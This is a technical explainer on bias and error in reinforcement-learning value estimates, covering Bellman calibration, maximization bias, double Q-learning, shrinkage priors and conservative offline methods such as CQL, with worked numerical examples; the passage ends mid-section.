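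Bellman error can help to track one method's progress, even though it is a poor way to compare methods. When Fujimoto and colleagues compared critics trained by the same method, on data from the policy being evaluated, Bellman error and value error were strongly correlated.

Their robots' environment had no randomness, which made the Bellman error easy to measure. Randomness makes this harder. Suppose state B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the estimate is 0.6. The Bellman error is zero, but the average squared difference between the estimate and the observed reward is 0.24. In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) remove most of this noise by training a second model to predict the average target from the state and action, then comparing the critic with that model on fresh data. They used this comparison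 to choose among trained critics, and it worked well on tasks ranging from healthcare problems to Atari games.

This is a good reply to the view that Bellman errors are useless for choosing a critic, but a small Bellman error doesn't prove that the critic is accurate. The guarantee in the same paper bounds the typical value error by the measured Bellman error times 1/(√ψ(1 − γ)), where ψ is the share of the data that covers the rarest combination of state and action. With 100 equally common combinations and a discount of 0.99, the multiplier is 1,000. Even a perfectly measured Bellman error of 0.001 would only guarantee a typical value error below 1, which is no help if returns lie between 0 and 1. If the data omit some combinations, the guarantee does not apply.

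### Bellman calibration

Early work on calibration in reinforcement learning dealt with predictions of what would happen next, rather than value estimates. In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) studied agents that learn a model of the world and plan with it. After each round of experience, they set aside some of the data and used it to correct the model's probabilities, so that events with a predicted probability of 80 percent happened about 80 percent of the time. On one simulated robot task, their agent matched the previous leading method with half as much data. They also noted that a model can be calibrated but useless if it gives every event the same average probability.

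van der Laan and Kallus (2025) bring calibration to the value estimates themselves in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A critic is *Bellman calibrated* if, among all the states with the estimate v, the average bootstrapped target is v:

E( r + γV̂(s′) | V̂(s) = v ) = v

This condition is weaker than requiring zero Bellman error in every state, because errors can average out within a group of states with similar estimates. It is also much easier to check, because one only has to average the targets within each group, however complicated the states are.

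An estimate can pass this test without being calibrated in the ordinary sense. In the earlier case, B covers two equally common situations, worth 0.9 and 0.3, that share an estimate of 0.6. Suppose A always leads to the better one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for A is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so an estimate of 0.54 passes the test, although the average return from A is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Van der Laan and Kallus accordingly call the condition a minimal requirement and not a guarantee of accuracy.

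They also propose a way to correct a finished critic without retraining it. The simplest version works like this:

1. Collect transitions that played no part in training the critic, and sort them into bins by the critic's estimate for the starting state.
2. Compute the target for each transition, using the current estimate for the next state.
3. Replace the estimate for each bin with the average target in that bin.
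4. Recompute the targets with the new estimates and repeat until the numbers settle, keeping the bins fixed.

Suppose the critic starts with estimates of 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, and B yields a reward six times in ten. The first round changes B to 0.6 but A only to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, because A's target still uses the old estimate for B. The procedure therefore has to repeat, and the second round brings A to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

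If the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated, the procedure adjusts the targets using two learned quantities: how much more or less often the evaluated policy would take each action, and the expected target after each action. The adjustment is correct on average if either quantity is right. Another version chooses the bins automatically by requiring that a higher original estimate never gets a lower corrected one. For practical use, van der Laan and Kallus recommend choosing the bins this way once and then keeping them fixed.

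They prove that with B bins and n transitions, the remaining Bellman calibration error is, with high probability, at most a constant times roughly √((B/n) log(n/B)), plus terms for errors in the adjustment and for stopping early. With 10 bins, this expression falls from 0.083 at 10,000 transitions to 0.011 at a million, but the constant is unknown, so these figures show only how fast the error shrinks. The proof assumes independent transitions, bounded rewards and estimates, and calibration data separate from the training data. Unlike many earlier guarantees, it does not assume that the critic's neural network could represent the true values. But if the policy often takes actions that are rare in the data, the adjustment becomes unstable.

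The guarantee for accuracy is looser. Van der Laan and Kallus show that the value error is at most a multiple of the sum of the Bellman calibration error and the error that would remain after the best possible relabelling of the critic's estimates. The multiple is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at a discount of 0.99, and it is larger still if the data cover the wrong states. Relabelling can't separate two situations that have the same estimate, so it can't repair the critic that gives 0.6 for both versions of B. It helps most when a critic ranks states well but has the wrong scale. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) likewise reports that recalibration substantially improved the calibration of reward models whose rankings were reliable.

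The experiments fit this pattern. In one simulation, van der Laan and Kallus trained a critic on 2,000 samples, then changed the scale of the rewards and fitted the correction on 100 new samples. This reduced the mean squared value error by 37 percent. They also tried the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with well-trained critics for 11 policies. There, the corrected estimates agreed better with their own targets but were hardly better at predicting returns. The recommended version reduced Bellman calibration error by 21 percent, but it left the mean squared Bellman error unchanged and reduced the error in each policy's predicted average return by only 2 percent.

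## Why does choosing the highest estimate make it too high?

Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest of them will usually be too high on average. Suppose two options are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. The higher estimate is −1 only if both errors are negative, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it is 1. Its average is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, even though both options are worth 0.

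The general proof is short. Write q(a) for the true value of option a, and Q̂(a) for an estimate of it that is right on average. Let b be the option with the highest true value. The highest estimate is never below the estimate for b:

max Q̂(a) ≥ Q̂(b)

Taking averages on both sides gives

E( max Q̂(a) ) ≥ E( Q̂(b) ) = q(b) = max q(a).

The two sides are equal only if b always gets the highest estimate. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or to follow a particular distribution. But an error that shifts all the estimates by the same amount can't change which one is highest, so it adds nothing to the bias.

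Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. The optimizer's curse is the same error as the maximization bias in Q-learning. In the simplest case, three options are all worth 0 and the errors in their estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment, which is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, is then 0.85.

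### What makes the bias larger or smaller

The bias grows with the number of options, because each one is another chance of a large positive error. Luke Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook figure of about 2 standard deviations for 30 equally good options. Rawat simulated how far the highest estimate exceeds the best true value, again with a standard deviation of 1:

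| Number of options | All options equally good | Best option ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.16 |

The bias is smaller in the last column because the best option more often has the highest estimate, and its estimate is unbiased. When Rawat cut the noise to a quarter, all the figures in that column fell below 0.005.

The bias also grows more slowly as the number of options increases. For n options and normal errors with standard deviation σ, the bias is at most σ√(2 ln n). *QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this bound to teams of cooperating agents, where each option is a combination of everyone's actions. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million combinations, but the bound is only about 5.7σ, compared with 1.8σ for one agent. This is an upper limit, so the actual bias may be smaller.

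Smith and Winkler also varied how much the options differ. They spaced the true values of three options evenly and measured the disappointment at each spacing. Their published figures were wrong, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced them with larger ones:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
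|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The corrected figure for a gap of 1 has two parts. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the best option's value by about 0.23, and the chooser loses another 0.31 by sometimes picking a worse option. The originally published figure is close to the first part alone.

In most real choices, nobody knows the gaps in advance. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for options whose true values vary at random. If the errors have variance V, and λ is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from the true values, then the chosen option's estimate is too high by

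√( V(1 − λ) ) × m,

where m is the average maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For eight options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, this is 1.42 if the options are all the same, 1.01 if half the variation is real, and 0.45 if nine tenths of it is.

### How Q-learning feeds on its own overestimates

Q-learning takes a maximum in every target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), so the same estimates determine both which next action looks best and how much it seems to be worth. If there are eight next actions, all truly worth 0, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 1.42. With a discount of 0.9, the target is then too high by 0.9 × 1.42 = 1.28 on average. The update passes this error on to Q(s, a), which is included in the maximum for the state before s, so the error can spread to earlier states. *The optimizer's curse*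 (Andrew Gelman, 2026) describes the same problem in decision trees, where taking the highest estimated payoff at each decision will overvalue the whole tree.

With a table of estimates and enough data the bias does disappear, but slowly. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, studied a state that leads to k equally good actions with normally distributed rewards. After the agent has tried each action N times, the bias in the estimate for entering that state is at least

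0.68 γσ √( ln k / N ),

where σ is now the standard deviation of a single reward. With eight actions, σ = 1 and a discount of 0.9, this is 0.88 after one try of each and 0.09 after 100 tries. Reducing the bound to a tenth of its size always takes 100 times as much data.

The target uses only the highest estimate for the next action, so it will probably include an estimate that is too high and leave out one that is too low. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derived separate upper limits for positive and negative errors, and the limit for positive errors can shrink more slowly. Lee also constructed examples in which positive errors last longer, though the difference between the limits doesn't prove that they do so in every run.

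### Double Q-learning

The bias arises because one set of estimates both picks the action and values it. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, separated the two jobs. The agent keeps two tables of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and after each step it does the following:

1. It chooses at random which table to update. Suppose it chooses Q₁.
2. It finds the next action a* that has the highest estimate in Q₁.
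3. It looks up the value of that action in Q₂, and sets the target to r + γQ₂(s′, a*).
4. It moves Q₁(s, a) part of the way towards the target and leaves Q₂ as it was.

If it chooses Q₂ instead, the tables swap roles. Each step of experience updates only one table, so the lucky rewards that made a* look good in Q₁ are mostly absent from Q₂. With eight actions all worth 0, the highest estimate in Q₁ averages 1.42, but an independent second estimate of the same action averages 0.

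This method can make the target too low. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, and the estimates in both tables have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Q₁ picks the better action 76 percent of the time. Q₂'s estimate is right on average for whichever action Q₁ picks, so the target averages 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 = 0.76, which is 0.24 too low. An ordinary maximum would average 1.20, which is 0.20 too high.

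Double Q-learning's underestimation can be large. In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested Q-learning and double Q-learning on a single state with 20 to 80 actions. Every action's rewards averaged 0, with a standard deviation of 10. After 10,000 updates, the highest Q-learning estimate was above 0 and the highest double Q-learning estimate was below it. Both errors grew with the number of actions. They attribute the negative error to a widening gap between the two tables' estimates of the same action. This explanation seems incomplete to me, because all the actions were equally good and a gap that is as likely to be positive as negative would average out. Part of the cause may be that the agent rarely retries actions that gave low rewards by chance, so their estimates stay too low.

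### What happened when the tables became neural networks

Deep Q-networks, which learned to play Atari games in 2015, showed the same overestimation. Double DQN, an early remedy published in 2016, picks the next action with the current network and estimates that action's value with an older copy, which the agent already keeps to stop its targets from changing too quickly. This adds almost no computation, but the older copy shares many of the current network's errors.

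Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, measured the remaining bias by training agents on 57 Atari games and comparing their predictions with the returns they then achieved. Double DQN's predictions were too high in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Their own agent has two sets of estimates on top of shared network layers. Each set has its own training objective, learns from different samples of stored experience, and estimates the value of the actions that the other picks. This agent overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the games and played better in 47, and its overall score was 31 percent higher.

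The new agent also updated its network half as often, which might have explained the result. But when Nagarajan and colleagues doubled its updates, the agent still overestimated less than Double DQN, although it played worse than before. Double DQN did not benefit from fewer updates.

Reducing the bias further did not improve play. With two completely separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the score was 23 percent above Double DQN's instead of 31 percent. Giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates further and made the agent play substantially worse. Shared layers let both sets of estimates learn from more data, which can outweigh the harm from the errors they share. The bias of an agent's estimates is therefore a poor predictor of how well it plays.

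Evaluating a finished policy also requires separate data. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studies rules that give a limited number of equally costly places to the cases with the highest scores. If the same data are used to learn and evaluate a rule, it looks better than it is. A common remedy is to predict each case's outcome with a model trained only on other cases. When the rule had already been learned from all the data, this made the bias worse, because the rule still favoured cases that looked promising by chance. A fair test requires learning the rule itself on one part of the data and evaluating it on another. Strictly, this tests the learning method rather than the particular rule that goes into use.

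### Taking the lower of two critics

Robots often choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to turn a motor, so they can't look up every option to find the highest estimate. They usually have a separate policy that proposes an action a′. TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic, two popular algorithms for such tasks, train two critics and use the lower of their estimates in the target:

r + γ min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

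This is called clipped double Q-learning. Besides using the lower of the two critics' estimates, it differs from double Q-learning in other ways. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that both critics estimate the value of the same action, learn from the same data and move towards the same target.

Taking the minimum of two estimates pushes the result down for the same reason that taking the maximum pushes it up. For any fixed action, the lower of two independent estimates with a standard deviation of 1 is too low by 0.56 on average. But the policy tends to propose actions that the critics overrate, so the two biases partly cancel, and the result can still be too high or too low. Suppose all the actions are worth 0 and the policy picks the one with the highest average of the two estimates. The lower estimate for the chosen action then averages +0.44 with eight actions and −0.17 with two.

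Researchers still find they need a correction like this. The agent in *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) learns a whole distribution of possible returns and drops the largest values from its targets. The agent performed substantially worse without this step.

Other researchers try to adjust the amount of correction. Li, Tan and colleagues use one table to pick the K actions with the highest estimates, then take the other table's highest estimate among those actions. This is double Q-learning when K is 1 and an ordinary maximum when K covers every action. The bias moves from negative to positive as K grows, so some value in between should nearly remove it. In the game Asterix, their agent's average return was at least 53 percent higher than that of the leading alternatives, but someone still has to choose K. Döring and colleagues instead vary the correction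 from one action to another. Their agent relies more on double Q-learning for actions whose estimated returns vary a lot compared with those of the alternatives, since those estimates are the most likely to be badly wrong. They observe that there is no rule for predicting whether Q-learning, double Q-learning or a larger group of critics will work best on a given task.

### When the bias changes the choice

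Gelman stresses that the curse makes the valuation too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the decision bad. If the evidence for every option is equally good and nothing else distinguishes them, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, though the agent should expect less from it than the estimate suggests. As with the tic-tac-toe player, an error shared by every estimate doesn't change which option the agent chooses.

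Choosing the highest estimate is riskier when some estimates have larger errors than others. A reader of Muehlhauser's essay illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. When the reader generated these labels at random, the highest was 60. Anyone who trusts the labels will take that box and get 45 coins instead of 50.

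An agent that chooses the highest estimate tends to pass over the options with the best evidence. Arbuzov makes a similar point about auctions. Suppose ten bidders compete for an item that is worth the same to all of them, and one knows its value exactly. If everyone bids their own estimate, that bidder wins only when the other nine all guess too low, which happens about one time in 500.

Learning agents can make the same mistake. In an example based on one by Döring and colleagues, going left leads to actions worth 0.2, and going right leads to eight actions worth −0.2 each. The estimates on the left are exact, while those on the right have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without discounting, the highest estimate on the right averages −0.2 + 0.5 × 1.42 = 0.51, so the agent usually goes right, even though going left is better. More experience of going right would correct the estimates,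 but the agent loses reward while it learns.

An overestimate is sometimes useful because it leads an agent to try an action that turns out to be good. Nagarajan and colleagues say their results agree with earlier findings that overestimation can help or harm, depending on the situation.

### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

The boxes suggest trusting a high estimate less if it is noisy. Smith and Winkler recommend doing this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. It requires a *prior*, a description of how the true values of such options are likely to vary, before anyone sees the estimates. If the prior and the errors both follow normal distributions, the corrected value is a weighted average:

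corrected value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards the prior mean, and it pulls noisier estimates further. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, so its variance is 16.

| Option | Estimate | Standard deviation of error | Weight w | Corrected value |
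|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 16/52 = 0.31 | 3.1 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 4.8 |

Option A has the higher estimate, but option B has the higher corrected value. This can happen only because the errors differ in size. If they were equally large, every estimate would get the same weight, and the correction would shrink the gaps between the options without changing their order.

If the prior is right, picking the highest corrected value causes no disappointment on average. One commenter on Muehlhauser's essay suspected that the corrected values would have the same problem as the original estimates, but the corrected values are calibrated, meaning that options given a certain value are worth that much on average. Someone choosing by the estimates needs this property, and unbiased estimates may lack it. In the example, options measured as noisily as A and estimated at 10 are worth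 only 3.1 on average.

### Karnofsky's case against taking estimates literally

The prior was given in the example, but in practice someone has to supply it, which has led to a dispute among people who compare charities. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) that donors who rank charities by explicit calculations based on rough guesses ignore how reliable each estimate is. By this method, a donor who could certainly save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should let the child drown if they guess wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. The method also gives charities no reason to be open about their results, since better evidence would not raise their ranking.

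His simplest example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one's rating more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate accounts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. The same formula would give the new restaurant 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

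Karnofsky also applies the normal formula to a problem called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens enormous harm if refused. A simple expected value calculation seems to favour paying, however unlikely the threat, if the harm is big enough. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the stranger's claim implies that paying is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is X, the corrected value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is corrected to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so bigger threats deserve less weight. This result depends on the error growing in proportion to the claim. If the error were a fixed size, a bigger claim would always have a bigger corrected value.

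Karnofsky does not think people can usually do these calculations formally. He asks whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from other deworming charities, health charities or all charities, and notes that nobody has the averages for any of these groups. He would rather state an intuition openly and let others criticise it. He also has more confidence in his intuitive objections than in the formal framework.

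### What if nobody knows the prior?

In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Chris Smith, a former GiveWell analyst, disputes Muehlhauser's description of the Bayesian solution as "rather straightforward". He accepts that the method may work very well for an organisation that has many past estimates and precise measurements of how the options turned out, but most donors have neither. He calls the proposal a wrong-way reduction, the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple-looking solution that turns out to be harder. Assuming that all outcomes are equally likely doesn't help in general because, as Smith puts it, "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution."

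He also questions Karnofsky's appeal to intuition. Anyone who can describe a prior can put it into the formula, even if they can't justify it. If Karnofsky can rarely do the calculation, then perhaps his intuitions aren't priors, and his approach is ordinary critical thinking with a mathematical name. Both men distrust the raw estimates and the formal corrections, so on this point they disagree more about what to call the approach than about what donors should do.

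The choice of prior can change which option comes out ahead. In the example of A and B, A leads again if the prior's standard deviation is above about 6.6, or if its mean is above 3.5. The restaurant comparison is less sensitive, as the older restaurant stays ahead even if the site adds only one average review to each instead of ten. Trying several plausible priors is therefore useful. If the same option leads under all of them, the chooser doesn't need to know which prior is right.

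Chris Smith's objection does not justify returning to the raw estimates, because taking them literally amounts to using an extremely wide prior. As the prior's standard deviation grows, the weight w approaches 1 and the corrected value approaches the raw estimate. Under such a wide prior, enormous values are no less plausible than ordinary ones, which for most choices is harder to defend than a rough guess at the prior.

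Chris Smith recommends evaluating options with several different models, consulting experts who think differently, and funding projects with observable results, rather than using a formula. Extra opinions help only if their errors differ. Arbuzov calculates that twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Critics trained on the same data can also have correlated errors.

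Many learning agents can correct overestimates more easily than donors can. A program that plays thousands of games can compare its estimates with the returns that followed and learn how far to lower the high ones. These comparisons help much less with options unlike any the agent has tried.

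## Why do errors spread when estimates are learned from other estimates?

Suppose an agent must learn from a fixed set of records without trying anything new. In state Z, the best recorded action is worth 1. Another action is worth 0 but never appears in the records, and the agent's neural network estimates its value at 3. Q-learning builds its targets from the highest next estimate, so with a discount of 0.9 it trains the state before Z towards 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 instead of 0.9. The state before that gets a target of 2.43 instead of 0.81.

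| State | Correct value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 1 | 3 |
| One step before Z | 0.90 | 2.70 |
| Two steps before Z | 0.81 | 2.43 |
| Ten steps before Z | 0.35 | 1.05 |

If the moves towards Z give no reward, the learned values satisfy the Bellman equation on every recorded step, just as the correct values would, so the error can't be detected from the records. The error can also change decisions in earlier states. If the agent could collect a certain reward of 2 one step before Z, it would turn it down for an estimated 2.7, go on to Z, choose b and get nothing.

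An agent that can act would soon try b, get 0 and lower its estimate. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (Omura, Ota and colleagues, 2025) shows why developers accept the risk of overestimation. In a small test environment, a critic whose targets used the highest next estimate approached the best possible values faster than one whose targets averaged over the current policy, because the second critic could approach those values only as the policy improved. Their method starts with the first kind of target and gradually moves to the second, which limits maximization bias. On ten simulated movement tasks, it raised the average score of TD3 from 493 to 740 and that of Soft Actor-Critic from 658 to 746.

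The example has only one wrong guess, but a network rarely matches its targets exactly, so every update can add a small new error. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) gives the simplest bound. If each bootstrap adds an error of at most ε, a chain of D bootstraps produces an error of at most Dε. Discounting shrinks each error as it passes back through the chain, which keeps the total below ε/(1 − γ). If ε is 0.01, a chain of 1,000 bootstraps can produce an error of 10 without discounting, or about 1 with a discount of 0.99. These are worst cases, in which all the errors have the same sign. Random errors partly cancel, although maximization bias favours the positive ones.

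### The deadly triad

Under some conditions, errors grow without limit. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, note that researchers commonly blame a combination called the *deadly triad*:

- bootstrapping
- function approximation, which means computing the estimates from a limited set of adjustable numbers, so that changing one estimate also changes others
- off-policy data, which come from a different policy than the one the agent is learning about

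A standard example, which also appears in Sutton and Barto's textbook, has two states and one adjustable number, w. The critic estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. The first state leads to the second, and the second ends the episode. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0 and w = 0 is exactly right. But the policy that gathered the data always took a different action in the second state than the agent's policy would, so the data don't show what reward the agent's policy would get there.

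Let w start at 1, with a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. The first state's estimate is 1 and its target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the update raises w by a tenth of the gap, to 1.08. This also raises the second state's estimate to 2.16 and the target to 1.944. The target has risen more than the first state's estimate, so the gap has grown from 0.8 to 0.864. Each update multiplies w by 1.08, and after 100 updates w is about 2,200.

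Removing any one part of the triad stops this growth:

| Change | What happens |
|---|---|
| None | w grows by 8 percent per update, without limit |
| Use actual returns instead of bootstrapping | w shrinks by 10 percent per update, towards 0 |
| Give each state its own table entry | The first estimate rises to 1.8 and stays there |
| Add data on what the policy gets in the second state | Each pair of updates multiplies w by 0.65, so it shrinks towards 0 |

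The table of separate entries still gives a wrong answer, but the error stays finite. Having all three parts doesn't guarantee divergence. In this example, w would shrink if the discount were below 0.5, and deep Q-networks learned to play Atari games with all three parts present.

Large networks' value estimates can still diverge. Abraham and colleagues trained critics for a simulated humanoid robot that must walk through a giant maze, which can take thousands of steps. The reward is −1 or 0 at every step, so no true value can be above 0. In 14 of 15 runs with ordinary one-step bootstrapping, the average estimate rose above 0 and eventually passed 900.

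### Values that no single policy could achieve

*Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) describes another problem caused by function approximation, called *delusional bias*. A bootstrapped target assumes that the agent will make the best choice in the next state. The estimate for that state assumes the best choice in the state after it, and so on. If the critic has too few adjustable numbers, there may be no setting of them that produces all of these choices together. The target is then a value the agent could never achieve by following its own estimates.

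Their example has four states in a row and no discounting. In each state the agent can stop or go on. Stopping ends the episode, except that in state 1 it pays 0.3 and has a 10 percent chance of moving the agent to state 4. Going on from state 4 pays 2 and ends the episode, and all other rewards are 0. The best plan is to go on every time, which is worth 2. But the critic has only two adjustable numbers, u and v, and computes its estimates like this:

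| State | Estimate for stopping | Estimate for going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v | 0.8u |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8u |
| 3 | 0 | −u |
| 4 | v | −u |

An agent that follows these estimates goes on from state 2 only if u is positive, and from state 3 only if u is negative, so it can't go on from both. The best policy it can represent is to stop in state 1 and go on if it reaches state 4. This policy is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, and setting u = −2 and v = 0.5 produces it.

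Q-learning moves away from that setting. The estimate for going on from state 3 is 2, so 2 is also the target for going on from state 2, where the current estimate is −1.6. The update therefore raises u, which lowers the estimates for going on from states 3 and 4. Lu and colleagues write that any update that raises the estimate in state 2 "undercuts the justification for it to be higher". If the agent acts at random half the time during training, u settles near −0.235 and v near 0.279. Stopping then has the higher estimate in state 4, so the agent misses the reward of 2 and its policy is worth only 0.3.

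Delusional bias differs from maximization bias because no estimate in this example is noisy, so more data would not help. When Lu and colleagues left out the conflicting updates, Q-learning found the policy worth 0.5. Their general remedy stores several values for each action, each with a list of the choices it assumes, and discards any value whose list becomes impossible. They prove that this method finds the best policy the critic can represent, but it needs a table of all states and actions.

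A larger critic could represent the best plan in this example. Lu and colleagues reply that any critic of fixed size has some set of choices that it can't make together. This shows that conflicts are possible in large networks, but not that they do much harm there. Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020), in *ConQUR*, looked for evidence in Atari games by adding a penalty that discourages a network from contradicting the choices its earlier targets assumed. The penalty raised scores in 15 of 19 games for deep Q-networks and in 17 for Double DQN. In Zaxxon, the deep Q-network's score rose from 5,533 to 10,520. However, they chose the best penalty strength for each game separately, which favours the new method, and the penalty might also help by making training steadier in general.

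Bootstrapping may not be the only cause. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) describes a closely related failure in agents that learn from complete returns. It occurs when an agent alternates between estimating a policy's values and switching to the actions with the highest estimates, but its critic can't represent everything it needs to.

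### Learning from fixed data

The guess of 3 for action b is an *extrapolation error*, a wrong estimate for something the data don't cover. Such errors are a particular danger in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset, as it might in medicine or robotics when trying new actions is risky or expensive. The agent takes the highest estimate among all the actions, including those whose estimates no record can correct.

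One remedy is to lower estimates where data are scarce. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) analyses a simple version that stores its estimates in a table and subtracts a penalty at each update, with larger penalties for actions that have fewer records. If the penalty is 1/√n for an action with n records, an action with 100 records loses 0.1 and one with 4 records loses 0.5. Bootstrapping passes these penalties back to earlier estimates, just as it does errors. With a discount of 0.99, the estimate at the start of a long chain of actions with 100 records each could fall by up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

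Counting doesn't work when almost every situation is new, as it is for a robot with continuous movements. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a method for neural networks, usually called CQL, that adds a penalty to the training objective:

Bellman error + α × ( average Q̂ over actions drawn from μ − average Q̂ over recorded actions )

Here Q̂ is the critic's estimate, α sets the strength of the penalty, and μ is a rule for picking actions. Minimizing the whole expression lowers the estimates for actions that μ picks and raises those for recorded actions. If an action is equally common among μ's picks and the recorded actions, the two effects cancel.

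In a common version, μ gives more probability to actions with higher current estimates. In state Z, where the recorded action has an estimate of 1 and b has one of 3, μ gives b a probability of about 88 percent, so b's estimate falls quickly. That probability drops to 27 percent when b's estimate reaches 0 and to 2 percent at −3, so the downward pressure on the estimate fades. Meanwhile, the Bellman error keeps the recorded action's estimate close to 1, or "anchored", in the words of the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The highest estimate in Z is then about 1, so the state before Z gets a target of about 0.9, which is correct.

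The CQL paper proves that, under its assumptions, the critic's expected value for the agent's policy is no higher than the policy's true value. This guarantee covers the average over the actions the policy might take, not each action, because the penalty can push the estimates for recorded actions too high. Bista reports that developers often set α between 1 and 10, or adjust it automatically to keep the critic from becoming "uselessly pessimistic".

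### What pessimism costs

CQL would have lowered the estimate for b in the same way even if b had truly been worth 5. It lowers estimates that lack evidence, whether or not they are too high, so it can make an agent ignore a good action that few people have tried.

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) works out the size of the underestimate when the critic has no approximation error. Apart from the penalty's strength α, the amount for each state is

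Σ ( π(a|s) − π_β(a|s) )² / π_β(a|s),

where π is the agent's policy, π_β is the policy that gathered the data, and the sum runs over all actions. Suppose the records contain an ordinary action 90 percent of the time and a better one 10 percent of the time. For a policy that always takes the ordinary action, the formula gives 0.11. For one that always takes the better action, it gives 9, which is 81 times as much, even though the better action does appear in the records.

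The same paper tested CQL on two simulated robots, using data that mixed expert and random behaviour. CQL's performance fell as the share of random behaviour grew. This fits the formula, since expert actions become rarer, but any method might do worse with a smaller share of good examples.

Low estimates cause another problem if the agent later starts to act and learn from experience. Suppose its policy earns 0.8 from some state, but CQL has pushed the estimate down to −2. The agent tries a poor action and gets 0.3. This is much better than −2, so the agent switches to that action and performs worse until it has corrected the other estimates.

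Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues designed Cal-QL, a variant of CQL published in 2023, to prevent this. It changes the first average in the penalty from Q̂(s, a) to

max( Q̂(s, a), V_ref(s) ),

where V_ref(s) is the value of a reference policy, typically the one that gathered the data. Developers can estimate this value from the recorded returns. Once an estimate falls below it, the penalty no longer pushes it down. If the reference value is 0.8, the good policy's estimate should stay near 0.8 or above, and the 0.3 won't tempt the agent. The "Cal" stands for "calibrated", but this only means that the estimates for the agent's policy are not below the reference value. It is a much weaker condition than calibration in the usual sense.

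An agent may be able to do without explicit penalties. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes an agent that learns a model of its environment, simulates many steps ahead, and uses a value estimate only for what comes after. This estimate tends to be too high, but its error matters less the more steps the agent simulates first. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 2 adds 1.8 to the target after 10 simulated steps and only 0.01 after 500. However, the learned model can also be wrong, and its errors can add up over a long simulation.

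### Does error grow with the length of the task?

The bounds allow errors to accumulate over a long task, but they don't show that this happens in practice. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* by giving offline agents far more data than usual. They used four difficult simulated tasks: guiding a humanoid through a giant maze, moving eight cubes with a robot arm, and solving two button puzzles. Their datasets ranged from a million to a billion recorded steps.

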